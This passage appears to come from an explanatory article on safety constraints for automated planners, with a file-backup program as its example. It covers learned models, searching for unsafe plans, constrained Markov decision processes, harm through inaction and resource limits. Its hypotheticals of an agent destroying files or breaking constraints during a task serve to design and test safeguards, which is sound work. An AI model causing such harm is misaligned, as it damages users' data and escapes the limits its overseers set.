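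### How many recordings it takes

The learned model is safe however few recordings there are. More recordings only make it more useful. Mordoch and colleagues proved that with at least

m ≥ (1/ε) · ( ln 3 · |F||A| + 2 ln 2 · |F||A| · (2e|F|/n)ⁿ + ln(1/δ) )

recorded plans, there is a probability of at least 1 − δ that the learned model will be good enough to solve a new problem of the same kind with probability at least 1 − ε. Here |F| is the number of atoms, |A| the number of actions, n the largest number of literals in the condition of an effect, and e ≈ 2.718.

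For 10 atoms, 5 actions, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 38,000 recordings if n is 1, 513,000 if n is 2, and 4.1 million if n is 3. They also proved that every algorithm with this safety guarantee needs a number of recordings that grows exponentially with n.

These are worst-case figures. In tests on six benchmark domains, with at most 100 recorded plans in each, the algorithm needed far fewer recordings. In three domains, ordinary planners solved all the test problems with the learned model, and in one a single recording was enough. They solved 25% in a fourth domain, 16% in a fifth (19% according to the paper's text), and none in the sixth. In the fourth and fifth, the learned models allowed nearly everything the real ones did, but the planners ran out of time or memory, probably because the learned preconditions were so complicated.

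The guarantee requires complete and error-free recordings. If they leave out whether the tape is writable, run 1 makes purge look harmless on any tape that holds A. The modeller must also know an upper limit for n. Suppose a copy disappears only if the tape is writable and the drive is idle, but the modeller has set the limit to 1. The copy would survive one run with a writable tape and a busy drive, and another with a protected tape and an idle drive. Each run would rule out one of the two conditions as the sole cause of the loss. The learned model would then allow purge when the tape is writable and the drive is idle, and the copy would be lost.

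People who write constraints for a learned model may also not know which atoms it contains, or how small an object must be for the atom "small" to apply, as Klassen, McIlraith and Muise point out in *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* (2022). But a learned model with a large vocabulary may be able to represent damage that nobody had thought of.

Many learned models come with no guarantee that a plan that is safe in the model will be safe when carried out. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) describes a planner that enforced a safety constraint inside a learned model of two control tasks. Between a fifth and a quarter of the episodes still ended in a violation. Most of these violations followed a plan that the model had flagged as unsafe, and the system had no fallback for such steps. A more accurate model would not have solved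 that problem, because the system still needed a safe action to take when it had no safe plan.

### Asking the planner for an unsafe plan

A modeller can also search a domain description for dangers before anyone uses it. Shrinah and Eder (2018), in *Goal-constrained planning domain model verification of safety properties*, do this by asking a planner for a plan that reaches the goal and breaks the safety rule. If the rule is

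always (on-tape(A) ∨ file(A))

the planner receives the opposite as its constraint:

sometime (¬on-tape(A) ∧ ¬file(A))

With the administrator's goal and the original actions, the planner finds the plan remove(A), remove(B), so the description permits an unsafe plan. If remove(f) has the extra precondition on-tape(f), an exhaustive search finds no unsafe plan, so every plan for this goal from this initial state keeps A. The method is also a good test of a constraint compiler, because the modeller can run it on the compiler's output.

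Earlier methods looked for a violation without requiring the plan to reach a goal. Shrinah and Eder argue that this produces false alarms, and they illustrate it with a diver who has to photograph a location in a cave. Each swim and each photo uses up one tank of oxygen. The safety rule is that the diver must never be underwater, away from the entrance, with no full tank in reach. They ran four searches, using the planner MIPS-XXL and Spin, a model checker, which is a program that explores a system's possible states to test a property:

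| What the search required besides a violation | Result |
|---|---|
| nothing | the diver swims in with one tank and is stranded |
| the photo | the diver takes the photo and is stranded |
| the photo and a return to the surface | the diver completes the job, dives again and is stranded |
| the same, with no actions after the goal | no violation found |

They regard the first three results as irrelevant, because a planner with the full goal would never return such a plan. That is reasonable for the first and third, but the second is more worrying because it shows that the diver's safety depends on every user remembering to ask for a return to the surface. A constraint should remove that dependence. A modeller should therefore also run the search with incomplete goals that a careless user might enter.

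The method covers one goal and one initial state at a time. Shrinah and Eder also limit their claim to planners that never include unnecessary actions, but their search doesn't fully enforce this restriction. If the order is to remove only C, the search can return remove(A), remove(C), even though removing A is unnecessary. Such a result is still useful because some planners return plans with unnecessary actions.

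Like a validator, this search can't reveal a loss if the description omits the effect that causes it.

### Unknown facts and unreliable actions

Suppose one backup in a hundred fails without an error message. The four-action plan then has a 1% chance of losing each file. With 100 files, the chance of losing at least one is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. A second backup reduces the risk per file to 1 in 10,000 if failures are independent, but no number of backups reduces it to zero. Taken literally, "never lose a file" would forbid the program from removing anything without a confirmed copy.

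The program can keep the rule if it has a reliable way to check the tape. It makes the backup, reads the copy back, and removes the file only if the copy is good. The plan then branches on the result of the check. No branch loses a file, but some may not reach the goal. The same approach works when the initial state is unknown. If C may or may not have a copy, the program can check the tape first or make a new backup. Without a reliable check, someone has to decide how much risk of losing a file is acceptable.

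Pynadath and Tambe (2001), in *Revisiting Asimov's First Law*, wrote a direct response to Weld and Etzioni's call to arms that covers uncertain outcomes. They used Markov decision processes, in which each action leads to several possible states with known probabilities and earns a reward. The solution is a policy, which gives an action for every state, and the usual aim is the highest expected reward. They added four types of constraint, which forbid or require particular states or actions. A longer account is Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2011), *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, which first appeared in a journal in 2002. If Pr(s) is the probability of ever reaching state s under the policy, the constraints on states mean:

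- forbidden: Pr(s) = 0
- required: Pr(s) = 1

For actions, the same conditions apply to reaching the state and taking the action there.

To enforce these constraints, the algorithm stores three values for each state: whether a forbidden event is possible from there (F), which requirements are certain to be met (N), and the expected reward (U). It compares actions by F, then by N, and by U only if the other two are equal. It works backwards from the forbidden states, ruling out any action that could lead to one. If it rules out every action in a state, it treats that state as forbidden too. Scerri and colleagues proved that the algorithm is correct and that the constraints increase the time per iteration by at most a factor proportional to their number.

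For an archive command that sometimes fails to write the copy, the algorithm gives the same result as regression. The program may use the command only if the tape already holds the file, however large the reward for free space. This holds whether the failure rate is 1% or one in a billion, so the guarantee doesn't depend on accurate probabilities. However, the list of possible outcomes must be complete.

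This strictness causes a problem when no policy can exclude a violation, for example because a disk can always fail. F records whether a violation is possible, but not how likely it is. If every option has the same F and N, the algorithm chooses by reward and may select a policy with a 50% chance of losing a file over one with a 1% chance. A program using this method should therefore stop and report when F is true in the initial state, or switch to minimising the probability of a violation.

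Unlike Weld and Etzioni's safety test, Pynadath and Tambe's approach went into daily use, in a system called Electric Elves whose software assistants rescheduled meetings and handled other chores for a research group. Ten people used it heavily between June and December 2000, and it monitored nearly 700 meetings over seven months. Some users forbade their assistants to move meetings to lunchtime. Others specified situations, such as being in their office at the time of the meeting, in which the assistant could only ask them what to do. A safety constraint of this kind leaves the decision to a person. The deployment shows that ordinary users can write such rules, but a meeting at lunchtime is a much smaller harm than the ones that worried Weld and Etzioni.

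### Other agents and harm through inaction

A plan that was safe when the planner made it can become unsafe if others can change the same objects, even if the planner has a perfect model of the program's own actions. For example, suppose the program backs up file A to tape and another program then overwrites the tape. When the first program removes A from the disk, the file is lost.

The simplest remedy is to check the real tape again immediately before removing the file, and to lock it so that nobody can change it between the check and the removal. Klassen, McIlraith and Muise suggest a broader kind of monitoring for future research. Existing monitors check whether the goal is still reachable, and theirs would also track which side effects have occurred or might still occur.

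Dont-disturb constraints do not prevent harm through inaction. If a user is about to delete the only copy of a thesis and the program does nothing, it has satisfied every such constraint. Weld and Etzioni call an agent vigilant if it prevents people from harming themselves. They point out that computers already do this in a primitive way by asking users to confirm that they want to delete all their files.

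Their proposal to name the agents that a constraint covers would go further. The name becomes the constraint's first argument:

- dont-disturb(self, C) restricts only the program.
- dont-disturb(Sam, C) makes the program try to stop Sam from violating C.
- restore(everyone, C) makes it clean up after everybody.

In "The First Law of Robotics", Weld and Etzioni doubted that a program should clean up after other people, partly because the program has no information about what those people are trying to do. If Sam decompresses a file to work on it, restore(Sam, compressed(f)) may lead the program to compress the file again while he is still using it, because it isn't told when he has finished.

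They also feared that the program might spend all its time looking for dangers. Dont-disturb is much easier to enforce, partly because a program can satisfy it by considering only its own actions, while a duty to prevent harm has no natural limit. Some later designers dropped the duty. *AutoRT* (2024) describes a system that uses large AI models to direct a fleet of robots under a "robot constitution" based on Asimov's laws. The constitution omits the words "through inaction" from the First Law because the robots can do only a limited amount and the designers didn't want to bias them towards inaction.

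A narrow duty to act is more practical. Pynadath and Tambe's required states and actions can express one, such as a duty to send an alert whenever the only copy of a file is in danger. An alert leaves the decision to the user, who knows things the program doesn't, but people will learn to ignore alerts if they get too many.

### Resources that a plan has to use up

A program can do harm by using too much of a resource it is allowed to use. A constraint that forbids using the resource or requires putting it back doesn't fit this case, because the job can't be done without using some of it up. For such cases, Weld and Etzioni proposed min-consume, which would keep that use to a minimum.

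Checking that a plan writes the smallest possible amount requires comparing it with other plans. A validator can execute a single plan, check whether it loses a file, and measure how much it writes to the tape. If the plan writes 8 GB, that measurement doesn't show whether 8 GB is the least possible, because another plan might compress the files first and write only 5 GB. To be sure, the planner has to rule out every plan that writes less, which may require examining them all.

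With two resources, there may be no best plan. If compressing the files saves 3 GB of tape but takes an extra hour, neither the plan that compresses them nor the plan that doesn't uses the least of both. Choosing between them requires deciding how much tape an hour is worth, which brings back the utility function that Weld and Etzioni wanted to avoid.

A fixed limit is usually the better choice. "Write at most 8 GB to the tape" is an ordinary numeric constraint that a planner can enforce as it adds each action. The limit caps waste but doesn't prevent all of it, since a plan that uses 8 GB where 5 would do still satisfies the constraint.

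### Checks before accepting a system

Someone who has to approve a planner with safety constraints can learn a good deal from a few practical tests:

- Ask the planner for a plan that breaks each hard constraint while reaching a typical goal. Repeat this with goals that leave out something a careless user might forget.
- Compare the model's predictions with recordings of real executions, particularly for commands that delete, overwrite or publish anything.
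- Remove a fact from the initial state, such as whether a file has a copy. The program should find out or assume the worst.
- Make an action fail halfway through a plan, and let another program change a protected object. See whether the program notices before its next irreversible step.
- Give an order that has no safe plan. The program should refuse it, leave everything as it was and name the requirements that conflict.
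- Set a limit for every resource that the program can use up.
- Find out who receives its warnings, and whether that person can act on them in time.
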